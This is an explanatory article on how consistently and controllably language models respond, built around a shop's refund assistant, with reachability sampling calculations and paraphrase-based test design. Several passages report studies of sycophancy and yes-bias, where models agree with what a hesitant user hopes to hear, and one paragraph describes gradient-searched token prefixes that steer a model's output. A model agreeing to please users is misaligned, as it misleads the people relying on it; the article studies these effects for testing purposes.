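The advice was also less stable for younger households. Averaged over the models, it moved by 20.4 points for households under 40 and by 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models limited how much stock they recommended to older clients.

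None of this is prompt sensitivity as defined earlier, because the two prompts contain different information. A client who has become more cautious should probably hold fewer stocks, but the advice should stay the same for a client who misread the question or was in a gloomy mood. Both clients could send exactly the same prompt, so a rule that the advice must change, or that it must not, would be wrong for one of them.

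Statistics offers a compromise, which is to discount the answer according to its reliability. Let x be the client's answer and m the answer that one would predict from her age, income and other facts. The best linear estimate of her real attitude is

m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. In the survey ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, which makes λ about 0.33. If a client's answer moves by one level, the adviser should therefore assume that her attitude has moved by a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much.

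That multiple is much less certain than the movements in the table. Its calculation counts every changed answer as an error, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and must have changed some people's attitudes. It also assumes that a model told that the answers are very reliable will respond to them as it would to a client's true attitude. At a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than any the researchers know of for a single question of this kind, six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be statistically compatible with the standard. The crisis alone does not explain the movement. For 171 people in Basel and Berlin who rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, six months apart, the change in rating moved the advice by 11.2 to 17.7 points.

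Discounting a client's answer also raises an ethical problem, because it partly replaces what she said with what people like her tend to say. A client who meant her answer would have good reason to object. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that answers to the risk question were not very reliable. This made the advice steadier for most models, but for clients who had refused to take any risk, the average recommended share of stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

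Asking the client worked much better. In a further test with 200 households, the models received the client's previous answer and a new answer one level away. When asked about the difference, the client said in one version that she had picked the wrong statement and in another that the change was deliberate.

- Without the question, the models could not distinguish the two cases and moved their advice by 33.5 points on average in both.
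- With the note about unreliable answers, the movement after a mistake fell to 17.8 points, but the response to a deliberate change also fell by about half.
- With the question, the movement after a mistake fell to 1.9 points, and the response to a deliberate change was 12% larger than without it.

The 33.5 points can't be compared with the 10 to 16 points in the main test, because every client's answer changed here. The 1.9 points are a best case, because Bakshi and colleagues supplied the question and scripted clear replies. In practice, the assistant may never ask, or the client may be unsure. Putting the question and the reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the benefit came from the extra information.

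An operator can therefore require the assistant to ask or check before answering, instead of requiring the same output or a different one. If a customer writes that she bought the headphones "about a month ago", the shop should want the assistant to ask for the date or look up the order rather than consistently say yes or consistently say no.

### Variety in creative work

However, people often want variety. Someone who asks for a bedtime story every evening does not want the same one, and a writer looking for ideas may reword her request to get different results. For such uses, a high score for identical output would indicate a bad product.

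The objection holds for content, but creative tasks have fixed requirements too. A bedtime story has to stay suitable for children, however the parent phrases the request. In one of Guo and Wolfe's tests, the developer tells an assistant to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three. The assistant should still write only one, though it may be a different poem each time.

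Even a refund assistant benefits from some freedom to vary its replies. A customer who writes twice in a week may find it odd to receive the same sentences, and using the same template for every reply could make it harder to address what she asked.

### Requirements for the refund assistant

A first version for the shop, with its 30-day policy, might look like this. It assumes the shop has decided to treat presents like any other purchase.

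What must not change:

- The refund decision stays the same when the customer changes only her spelling, grammar, tone, choice of words or name, or mentions that the headphones were a present.
- The line for the payment program always has the label "decision" and one of three values: "yes", "no" or "ask".

What must change:

- The decision goes from "yes" to "no" when the purchase date moves from 30 days ago to 31.
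- The decision follows the new limit when the shop changes the refund period in the system prompt.
- The decision becomes "ask" when the date is missing, vague or in conflict with the order record, and "yes" or "no" once the date is clear.

What may vary:

- The greeting, the order of the sentences and the amount of sympathy can differ from one reply to the next, as can the length, up to 120 words.

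Each requirement in the first two groups also needs a tolerated failure rate, which should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Software can detect a missing label and request a new reply before the customer notices. A wrong "no" is harder to catch, because the customer may believe it and keep the headphones.

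## Testing whether the desired output can be reached at all

The shop requires each reply to be at most 120 words. Before spending a week rewording the system prompt to meet this limit, an employee can find out whether any instruction would work by running the model many times and recording its outputs. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers check what a machine can do before they design its controls.

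### Steering a single token

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) were early to apply these ideas to language models. They define "meaning" mathematically and prove that, within the space of meanings, suitable prompts can almost certainly steer a chatbot to any state. They add that an adversary could do the same. The proof assumes a "well-trained" model, a condition they believe today's models largely meet.

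Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that a theory restricted to meaningful sentences is hard to use in practice, since real systems also receive gibberish. They took passages from Wikitext, a standard text dataset, and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of each passage so that greedy decoding would continue it with a chosen token. In three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely. Adding four or fewer tokens sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

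These results show that a prompt that produces the desired output often exists, but not that a person would think of it. The search used the model's gradients to pick tokens, and the added text did not have to make sense. The search also controlled only one output token, whereas a 120-word reply contains well over a hundred.

### A conversation as a control system

GenCtrl, the toolkit from Cheng and colleagues, tests whole replies to ordinary prompts. It treats a conversation as a control system in which each turn is one time step. The model starts from an initial prompt, the user supplies an input at each turn, and a fixed rule called the readout converts each reply into a measured value. The readout could be a word count to measure length, or a classifier that scores formality from 0 to 1.

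The reachable set contains every measured value that can be obtained from one starting prompt with the available inputs. In symbols,

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give yₜ = y}

where x₀ is the starting prompt, U is the collection of available inputs and yₜ is the measured value at turn t. A system is controllable on a set of values if, at some turn, that set is reachable from every starting prompt. For the shop, the customer's message would be the starting prompt, which it cannot choose, and the instruction about length would be the input.

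Nobody can check this definition exactly, so Cheng and colleagues relax it in three ways:

- They divide a continuous scale into bins and accept a near miss. A formality of 0.33 counts as reached if the model gets within a chosen tolerance of it.
- They ignore any bin that comes up with a probability below a threshold p when the inputs are drawn at random.
- They require success from most starting prompts instead of all. The α-controllable set contains the values that at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts can reach.

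In the paper's example of the last point, a conversation has four possible openings, and each of the sentence lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can be reached from three of them. With α at 25%, all four lengths are in the controllable set, even if a different opening fails for each length.

### How many conversations to run

One algorithm estimates the reachable set for a single starting prompt. It draws inputs at random, runs the conversation to the chosen turn, records the measured value, and repeats this m times. Every value it has seen, along with anything within the tolerance, goes into the estimate. With N bins, the required number of conversations is

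m ≥ max(N, ln(δ_R / N) / ln(1 − p))

where δ_R is the accepted risk of missing a bin. The formula follows from a short argument. A bin with probability p or more stays empty through m conversations with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. The chance that at least one of N such bins stays empty is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m, and setting this equal to δ_R gives m.

A second algorithm estimates the controllable set. It draws k starting prompts at random, runs the first algorithm on each, and keeps only the values that appear in all k estimates. Here

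k ≥ ln(ε × δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

where ε limits the error from values that pass wrongly and δ_C is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, since every one of the k estimates has to be right.

Suppose the shop divides reply lengths of up to 200 words into ten bins. It ignores bins with a probability below 5%, lets at most 10% of starting prompts fail, and sets both ε and δ_C to 0.05.

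- Starting prompts: ln(0.0025) / ln(0.9) = 56.9, so the shop needs 57.
- Conversations from each, with δ_R at 0.0009: ln(0.00009) / ln(0.95) = 181.6, so it needs 182.
- Total: 57 × 182 = 10,374 conversations.
- Overall confidence: 0.95 × 0.9991^57, or about 90%.

The risk δ_R has to be so small because it applies 57 times. If the shop set it to 5%, it would need only 104 conversations per starting prompt, but the guaranteed confidence would fall to about 5%. With up to five turns each, 10,374 conversations can produce almost 52,000 replies.

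In practice, the formula for m gives a somewhat larger number of conversations than necessary. Cheng and colleagues collected 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B as an approximate ground truth, then ran the first algorithm 200 times. About 40 conversations were enough to reach the 95% confidence they wanted, while the formula gave 104.

The paper's numbers are worth recalculating before use, because at least one is wrong. In an example that tests a model's toxicity with eight bins, a threshold of 0.1% and a 5% risk, the paper gives 2,204 samples, but the correct number is 5,073. The paper's calculation uses a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural logarithm in the denominator. Using only 2,204 samples would guarantee a confidence of only about 12%.

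### What a pass and a fail mean

A pass is strong evidence that at least 90% of starting prompts can reach the value. If fewer could, the chance of the value appearing in all 57 estimates would be below 0.9^57, or 0.25%, provided the estimates are accurate. The 5% threshold is not a strict cutoff, though, because a value that comes up in 4% of conversations from every starting prompt would very probably pass too.

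A fail is much weaker evidence. A value that 95% of starting prompts can reach meets the shop's requirement of 90%, but there is only a 5% chance that all 57 sampled prompts will reach it (0.95^57). Cheng and colleagues write that their procedure has no false negatives, but this can't be right for values that most starting prompts can reach and a few can't. The shop can learn more from the same conversations by counting how many starting prompts reached each value. If 54 out of 57 did, the true share is probably between 85% and 98%.

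### Text experiments

The formality experiment from the first section tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Cheng and colleagues had another model write 61 conversation openings and ran 204 conversations from each, with a randomly chosen formality each time. The feedback after a miss included the requested and actual scores.

Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the full range within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. Five examples were enough for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B to cover the full range, but SmolLM3-3B still covered only 57%. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B also covered more of the range with five examples and one turn than with no examples and five turns of feedback, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

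Even as feedback accumulated, the models often overshot the target, so that a text that had been too informal became too formal at the next attempt. In other cases they got stuck at nearly the same score. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31%, its first reply scored 99.72% and its next three scored between 99.62% and 99.64%. Its fifth reply repeated the second word for word. All of the scored replies still counted as reaching the target, because the tolerance was ten percentage points.

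The same conversation shows how much the result depends on the readout, which here was a classifier that measured only formality. Qwen3-4B kept repeating one sentence that told someone to proceed to a designated location, which is formal but hardly a story. Even one of the example "stories" in the prompt was a greeting.

The researchers set three other text tasks: writing a string of 1 to 10 characters, writing a sentence with a given average word length, and producing an even or an odd number. For each task, the conference version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues gives the coverage, which is the share of possible values in the estimated controllable set, with five examples and five turns.

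| Task | Decoding | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Greedy | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Formality | Sampled | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| String length | Greedy | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| String length | Sampled | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length | Greedy | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Average word length | Sampled | 51% | 9% | 64% |
| Even or odd | Greedy | 0% | 100% | 50% |
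| Even or odd | Sampled | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No model was best at everything, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was perfect on formality and on even and odd numbers, but it could hardly vary its word length and tended to answer that task with stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. The models did worst when the requested words were long. This may be partly because the prompt gave "Stop redistribution!" as an example of an average word length of 10 letters, when its average is 9.

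SmolLM3-3B usually produced the kind of number requested, even though it scored zero and The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* reports that it "fails completely" at this task. A value drops out of the controllable set if even one of the 61 openings never leads to it, so a model can score zero if one opening never leads to even numbers and another never leads to odd ones. Gemma3-4B lost half its coverage for the same reason, although it followed the request almost perfectly on average.

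The sampled results for the two tasks with whole-number answers are less reliable. Cheng and colleagues ran ten conversations per opening for string length and two for even and odd numbers, which is enough to try every possible request once under greedy decoding. They report the same sample sizes for sampled replies, but the formula would then require about 170 conversations per opening, even with only two possible values.

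In tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples, coverage of formality kept growing up to the largest model, but faithfulness to the request improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random.

### Counting and placing objects in images

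The image experiments covered four text-to-image models. One prompt requested a white background with 0 to 20 objects of a given kind, for 80 kinds of object, and object-detection software counted the results. FLUX-s, the best of the four, produced more objects when the prompt specified more, with a correlation above 0.9, but its typical error was 3.5 objects. Results also varied a lot with the kind of object. Some of the error may come from the detector, since the counts don't show whether an object was badly drawn or the software missed it.

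Another prompt asked for one object in a corner or in the centre. The models put it in the centre most often, then in the bottom corners, and least often in the top corners. FLUX-s placed the object in all five positions, but far from reliably.

When asked for specific levels of colour saturation, FLUX-s and SDXL produced images at every level from grey to vivid, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call saturation "not controllable" in their main text but call the same two models "theoretically controllable" in the appendix. The appendix follows the formal definition, which requires only that every level occur, while the main text seems to use the word in its everyday sense. The prompt gave a percentage but no subject, so the variation may just reflect what the models happened to draw.

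All the image tests began from an empty starting prompt, so they don't show whether earlier text in a conversation would change what the models can reach.

### Reaching a value without obeying the request

Coverage records only whether each value appeared, so a program that ignored the request and answered at random would score 100%. This may be why sampling raised SmolLM3-3B's coverage from 0% to 100% on even and odd numbers, even though it made all three models less faithful to the request.

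Cheng and colleagues therefore report three other measures next to coverage. One is the average distance between the requested value and the measured one. The others are correlations, which show whether higher requests lead to higher values and whether the relationship is close to a straight line. Together they tell an operator what kind of remedy could work:

- If coverage is high and the outputs rise with the requests but miss them by a regular amount, the operator can translate its requests, like the shop that asks for 20 words to get 50.
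- If coverage is high but the outputs have nothing to do with the requests, as with saturation, changing the number in the prompt is useless. The operator can still generate many outputs, measure them all and keep one that fits.
- If a value never appears, the operator needs different inputs, such as examples or a new template, or a different model.

### How far the results carry

The guarantee applies only to the inputs, readout and starting prompts that the tester chose. In the formality experiment, every input used the same template with a different number in it. SmolLM3-3B failed to cover the range with that template, but it might do better with an instruction to write like a butler or a teenager. The starting prompts were also easy, because they had nothing to do with formality. A shop that wants short replies should include some harder ones in its test, such as messages from angry customers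 who demand a long explanation.

A test of one attribute can miss damage to others. For example, an assistant that learns to stay below 120 words could start leaving out the return address. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures several attributes of a text and divides the error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction, and side effects, which are unrequested changes. Side effects were common even in strong language models. Training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, reduced the overall error but did not eliminate side effects.

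GenCtrl can handle several attributes together, but it needs more sampling as the number of bins grows, mainly because the threshold p has to fall. With 100 equally likely bins, each has a probability of 1%, so a threshold of 5% would ignore all of them. If p stayed fixed, the number of bins would have little effect in the formula. The table keeps the other settings from the shop's example and sets p to half the probability each bin would have if all were equally likely.

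| Bins | Threshold p | Conversations per starting prompt | Total with 57 starting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 27 | 1,539 |
| 10 | 5% | 182 | 10,374 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2,318 | 132,126 |

Cheng and colleagues suggest using few bins where possible, for example only "safe" and "unsafe". The shop could use two bins, "up to 120 words" and "longer", which would cut its test from 10,374 conversations to 1,539.

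The largest language model in the study had 14 billion parameters. The Decoder points out that the study therefore excludes models many people use every day, such as GPT-5. The improvement with size in the Qwen3 family gives some reason to expect better coverage from larger models, but little reason to expect better faithfulness, which had nearly stopped improving. The method needs only prompts and outputs, so an operator can run it on a commercial model without access to the weights.

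Tests with automatic inputs also don't measure whether a person can write a prompt that works. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked people to get a model to reproduce an output it had already produced, so the target was certainly within the model's abilities. Both the text-to-image models and the language models in their large user study still did poorly. For image models, the researchers used reinforcement learning to build a different way of steering, which more than doubled performance on the task. If the shop's own test succeeds with machine-written instructions, the shop should repeat it with instructions written by the employee who will maintain the system prompt.

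## Building a set of equivalent prompts

The shop wants its refund decision to stay the same however a customer phrases her request. To test this, it needs several equivalent prompts for each request. If the wordings are too similar, the test will miss problems that customers later run into. If one prompt asks for something different, the test may count a correct answer as a failure.

The shop can build its set in five steps:

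1. Collect real requests and write down the right decision for each.
2. Choose which kinds of change to test.
3. Produce variants of each request, with one kind of change at a time.
4. Check that each variant still calls for the same decision.
5. Set some requests aside for a final test.

### Starting from real requests

People's wordings differ more than a tester would probably guess. The market research firm SparkToro asked 142 people to write a prompt about headphones for a family member who travels. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, almost no two prompts looked alike, and their similarity in meaning was only 0.081. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on producing test prompts, rejects paraphrases that score below 0.75 against the original, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. The two measures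 may differ, but many of the SparkToro prompts would probably fail that filter. Some of the gap may be due to content, since a person who mentions a budget has asked for something slightly different.

The answers varied less than the prompts. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses. In a separate test that repeated identical prompts, ChatGPT and Google's AI search each gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. An assistant could therefore be fairly consistent about which brands it mentions and still fail a test that requires identical lists.

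SparkToro ran the study with Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers and so benefits if it is worth measuring how often a brand appears. SparkToro's co-founder Rand Fishkin disclosed this and said he had expected such tracking to be pointless. The study is not peer-reviewed, and the volunteers used their own settings.

A shop that answers customers by email has plenty of real requests to use, though it should remove names and order numbers first. A new shop can copy SparkToro's method by describing a situation to volunteers and having each write a message. If the description says "refund", many will probably write "refund" too, so a picture of the headphones and a receipt may work better.

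### Kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and separators | Semicolons instead of line breaks between the examples in the system prompt | Whether results depend on the operator's formatting |
| Typing | "headphones bougth 20 days ago, refund??" | Whether hurried customers get worse decisions |
| Synonyms | "money back" instead of "refund" | Whether the decision depends on a particular word |
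| Sentence structure | "The headphones were bought by me 20 days ago" | Whether the order of the sentence matters |
| Style and dialect | A formal letter or a chatty message | Whether some groups of customers get worse decisions |
| Form of the question | "I can still return them, right?" | Whether the assistant tends to agree or to say yes |

Scoring each kind of change separately helps because their effects can cancel out. When Chataigner and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on questions about social bias, its accuracy changed by only 0.12% on average over five kinds of change, but it rose by 1.9% with a formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. These differences are small, and the paper compares many combinations of model, subject and kind of change, so some of the larger swings it reports will be due to chance.

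### Layout and separators

In an early study of layout, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change a model's score by up to 76 points on some tasks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* and test an even smaller change. They put a few worked examples before each question and varied only the character between the examples, using 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break.

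On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the spread (the difference between the best and the worst score) was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B still had a spread of 16 points. The researchers could move any model in their ranking to first place by picking the right character. On ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, the same four models had spreads of only 2 to 10 points.

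GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, at 46 points. It scored 79% with "@" between the examples and 33% with a question mark. But its average over all the separators was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it is a poor measure of how a typical separator performs. It also can't shrink as a tester adds more options.

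Customers never choose the separators in the shop's system prompt, so the shop can test a few sensible layouts once, keep one that works, and leave separator changes out of the customer messages.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Paraphrasing can also change which model scores best. According to *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), Mizrahi and colleagues showed this in 2024 by rewording the instructions in a large set of tests. To find out whether word choice or grammar matters more, Kostić and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B produce two versions of each question in three tests, one with synonyms and one with a different sentence structure, such as passive instead of active. They then ran 23 models on the originals and both versions.

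On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing the structure lowered it by 1.6. The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract understanding of grammar.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on this. The original question describes an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow and asks which approach expresses it. The correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed "Expectancy-value", another established name in psychology, to "Anticipation-benefit". The original tests whether a model knows the theory's name, while the variant tests whether it can recognise the theory under an invented one. The rewriting instructions said to preserve specialist terms, but Llama changed them anyway. The paper doesn't describe any human check that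 would have caught this.

Two other results fit this explanation. In SQuAD, a test where models find the answer in a passage, the researchers kept the wording of the answer unchanged. Synonyms then lowered scores by 3.4 points and changes in structure by 2.7, a much smaller difference than on MMLU. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. If the rewriting had removed the names of theories, one would expect the models that knew the most names to lose the most. Neither result settles the matter, since SQuAD differs from MMLU in other ways and very weak models have little accuracy to lose.

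*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it reworded a prompt that labels data for business research. Restructuring the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings, while using synonyms shifted them by only 3 points from the original, which was not statistically significant. The experiment reworded only one prompt, but the two studies together give the shop no reason to leave out either kind of change.

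### Questions that invite a yes

A customer can ask "Can I still return these?" or "Is it too late to return these?" The refund decision should be the same, but one question calls for a yes and the other for a no. An assistant that favours the word "yes" will get one of them wrong.

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes-or-no questions using synonyms, antonyms, and two strengths of wording that seeks agreement. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms were particularly likely to make their answers inconsistent. Some of these tendencies were present before the models were trained to answer users.

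*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a useful design for separating a preference for agreement from a preference for one word. It asks the same question in five forms: a neutral choice between two options, a yes/no question, "do you agree", "don't you agree", and a negated form where "no" expresses agreement. A model whose decision follows the user in every form is agreeing, while one that answers "yes" even in the negated form may favour the word itself.

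*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 106 models. Parikh took 20 personal decisions without a right answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, and asked the models about both options. The table shows how often the models agreed, on average.

| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
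|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models agreed more with a hesitant user than with a confident one in all three wordings. With the first wording, 103 of the 106 models showed this pattern. A model that answered consistently would agree at most half the time, because Luna and Willow cannot both be the better choice. The 68% agreement rate is well above that. Some of the excess may be legitimate, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can also mean that Luna might be better.

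The effect of "right?" depends on the neutral question. It lowers agreement by 17 points in the third row but by only 1 in the second. A tester who tried only one neutral wording could conclude either that leading questions reduce agreement or that they have almost no effect. Parikh also found that "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in all but one model, even though it reveals the same preference as "right?". The shop should therefore include several kinds of leading question.

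These variants are not strictly equivalent to a neutral question, because they reveal which answer the customer hopes for. They still belong in the shop's test, since the customer's hopes are irrelevant under its policy. No such policy applied to Parikh's decisions, so the results do not show how often an assistant would grant a refund it should refuse.

### Opinions and judgements

Equivalence is harder to establish for opinions, because a small change in wording can change what a person is agreeing to. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each with the help of a language model. Five models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of the answers matched the model's most common answer to that question. GPT-3.5 Turbo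 and Llama 3 70B were less consistent.

One author checked all the paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them, but some doubtful ones remained. In the paper's example, the first question is whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase is about whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another is about whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could agree with the last idea, because rent and food are also a burden, and still want students to pay some tuition. A model that answers these questions differently isn't necessarily inconsistent.

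*BiAxisBias* (2026) reduces this risk by banning certain words from its prompt templates. Every question is about whether the model agrees with a statement, so the templates may not contain "accurate", "true", "plausible" or "acceptable", which would make the question about facts or approval instead. Even so, an average of 10.5% of the answers changed at least once across three wordings. But 6.25% changed across three runs of an identical prompt, so much of the variation was not caused by wording.

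Milder rewordings seem to change models' judgements little. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked models to "comment on", "evaluate" or "analyze" a narrator's conduct, or to say what they thought of it. In most cases, four of the five wordings led to the same judgement. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about the ordinary meaning of words, using nine prompt variants that included negation and a reversed order of answers. None of the models was consistent across all nine.

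### Losing the output format

A rewording can also change the form of the answer. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and ran them on five small models at temperature zero. For variants of requests that called for only a label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies contained the right label anywhere. Liu and Meng report that the rest were conversational prose, and that the type of task predicted this better than the choice of model.

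The 22% figure would be alarming for a program that pays refunds, but it needs careful reading. A model can give the right label, a wrong label, or no label. A variant is also a fair test of format only if it still asks for the label. If a paraphrase turns "Reply with one word: positive or negative" into "How does this review feel?", a sentence is a good reply.

The shop can avoid the problem by keeping its instruction about the "decision" line in the system prompt and changing only the customer's message. Any loss of format is then a real failure. To test whether the instruction itself is fragile, the shop can reword it separately.

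### Many variants of too few requests

In a five-day project in July 2026, students on an AI safety course tested 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and formatting to changes in sentiment. The students expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but with so few prompts they found no clear trend for model size or depth of change.

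They used only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times. A yes/no score based on two prompts therefore has eight answers per variation and model. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 points, so the test could hardly have detected a moderate effect. They also ran each original prompt 20 times to measure how much the output varies between identical runs. Even counting those runs, running each variation once instead of four times would have allowed about 2.7 times as many original prompts with the same total number of runs.

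In the sycophancy test, almost all of the models' scores changed more between variations than between repeated runs of the same prompt. Presenting a request as hypothetical also increased sycophancy fairly consistently, although a hypothetical request may not be equivalent to a real one. The effect was weaker in more capable models, but that relationship came largely from a few older Llama models. Language models wrote the variations and judged the answers, and they could have made errors in both tasks.

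### Machine wording and human wording

A language model can write a thousand paraphrases in minutes, but they tend to resemble each other. When Chataigner and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to paraphrase test questions, the team's filters classified most of the results as formal rewrites or synonym substitutions. The filters make many mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a test set built this way would contain many formal prompts and few casual ones.

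Machine paraphrases may also be easier for a model to process, since they are fluent and correctly spelt. Zhu and colleagues found that typos reduce accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker spelling and vocabulary were associated with slightly worse responses. But "Ladder of necessities" shows that a machine can produce wordings harder than anything a person would write. The shop can see which effect is larger by comparing its assistant's error rates on real messages and on machine paraphrases of the same requests.

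If a language model writes the paraphrases, specific instructions help. Chataigner and colleagues gave the models a separate rule and example for each kind of change, and told them what not to change. Three people then judged whether 4,452 paraphrases followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Only about a third of ChatGPT's attempts to switch between active and passive were valid. DeepSeek's synonym paraphrases were valid 62% of the time, but because the model offered several versions of each sentence, 98% of the original sentences had at least one valid paraphrase.

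### Checking that the task is the same

Automatic filters can remove some of the bad variants. Chataigner and colleagues combined a minimum similarity in meaning, a language model's score for how natural the sentence is, and a grammatical check for each rule. Human judges accepted 93% of the formal rewrites that passed these filters, but only 43% of the changes between active and passive voice. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since two judges agreed only slightly better than chance on whether synonyms were valid.

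Similarity is a poor test of whether a refund decision should change, because one short phrase can matter more than the rest of the message. The shop can instead give each variant to two employees, with the refund policy but without the original message or expected decision. Each employee writes down "yes", "no" or "ask". If either answer differs from the decision recorded for the original, the variant needs another look.

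Suppose the original prompt is "Can I get a refund on headphones I bought 30 days ago?" Under the 30-day policy, the right decision is "yes".

| Variant | Employees' decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "headphones bought 30 days ago, refund??" | Yes | Keep |
| "Is it too late to return headphones I bought 30 days ago?" | Yes | Keep, and score the decision line rather than the first word of the reply |
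| "I bought headphones a month ago. Can I have my money back?" | Ask | Remove |
| "Do you give refunds on headphones?" | Ask | Remove |

The third variant isn't equivalent to the others, although it sounds like an ordinary paraphrase, because a month can have 31 days and on day 31 the right decision is "no". An assistant that asks for the exact date is responding correctly, but a careless test would count this as inconsistency. Instead of discarding such variants, the shop can move them to the part of the test where the right decision is "ask".

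When Chataigner and colleagues found no valid paraphrase for a sentence, they used the original in its place. This keeps the number of questions constant but makes a model look steadier than it is, because some of the "variants" are identical to the original. The shop should leave those slots empty and report how many there are.

### Prompts for the final test

An employee who keeps adjusting the system prompt until every test passes may end up with an assistant that handles only those messages. If the shop has 60 requests with five variants each, it could set aside 20 requests and all their variants before anyone starts adjusting the prompt. If it instead set aside some variants of every request, the employee would already have worked with the same purchases and dates in other words, and the final test would be too easy.

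The shop could also reserve one kind of change for testing, such as dialect or questions with antonyms. If the assistant does well on the 20 new requests but badly on the reserved kind, the improvements apply only to the kinds of wording the employee had in mind.

Once someone uses the results from the reserved prompts to change the system prompt, those prompts are no longer a fair final test. They belong with the other 40 requests, and the shop needs new reserved prompts for its next final test. Customers will supply these once the assistant is in use.

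## Measuring the effect of wording apart from chance

The shop now has several wordings of each customer request. Before it can attribute a different refund decision to the wording, it has to send each prompt several times unchanged and measure how often the decision varies by chance.

### Asking the same question ten times

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from papers in business journals and asked ChatGPT whether research supported each one. They submitted every hypothesis ten times in identical words. According to SciTechDaily, ChatGPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and ChatGPT-5 mini 80% in 2025. The answers were consistent for only about 73% of the hypotheses, and in several cases they split five to five.

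If "consistent" means that all ten answers matched, the score depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that answers "true" 95% of the time has a 90% chance of answering "true" in both of two runs, but only a 60% chance of doing so in all ten (0.95^10).

The accuracy figures also make ChatGPT look better than it was. It recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. This figure and the overall scores together imply that at least 72% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have been right at least 72% of the time, with perfect consistency.

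### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

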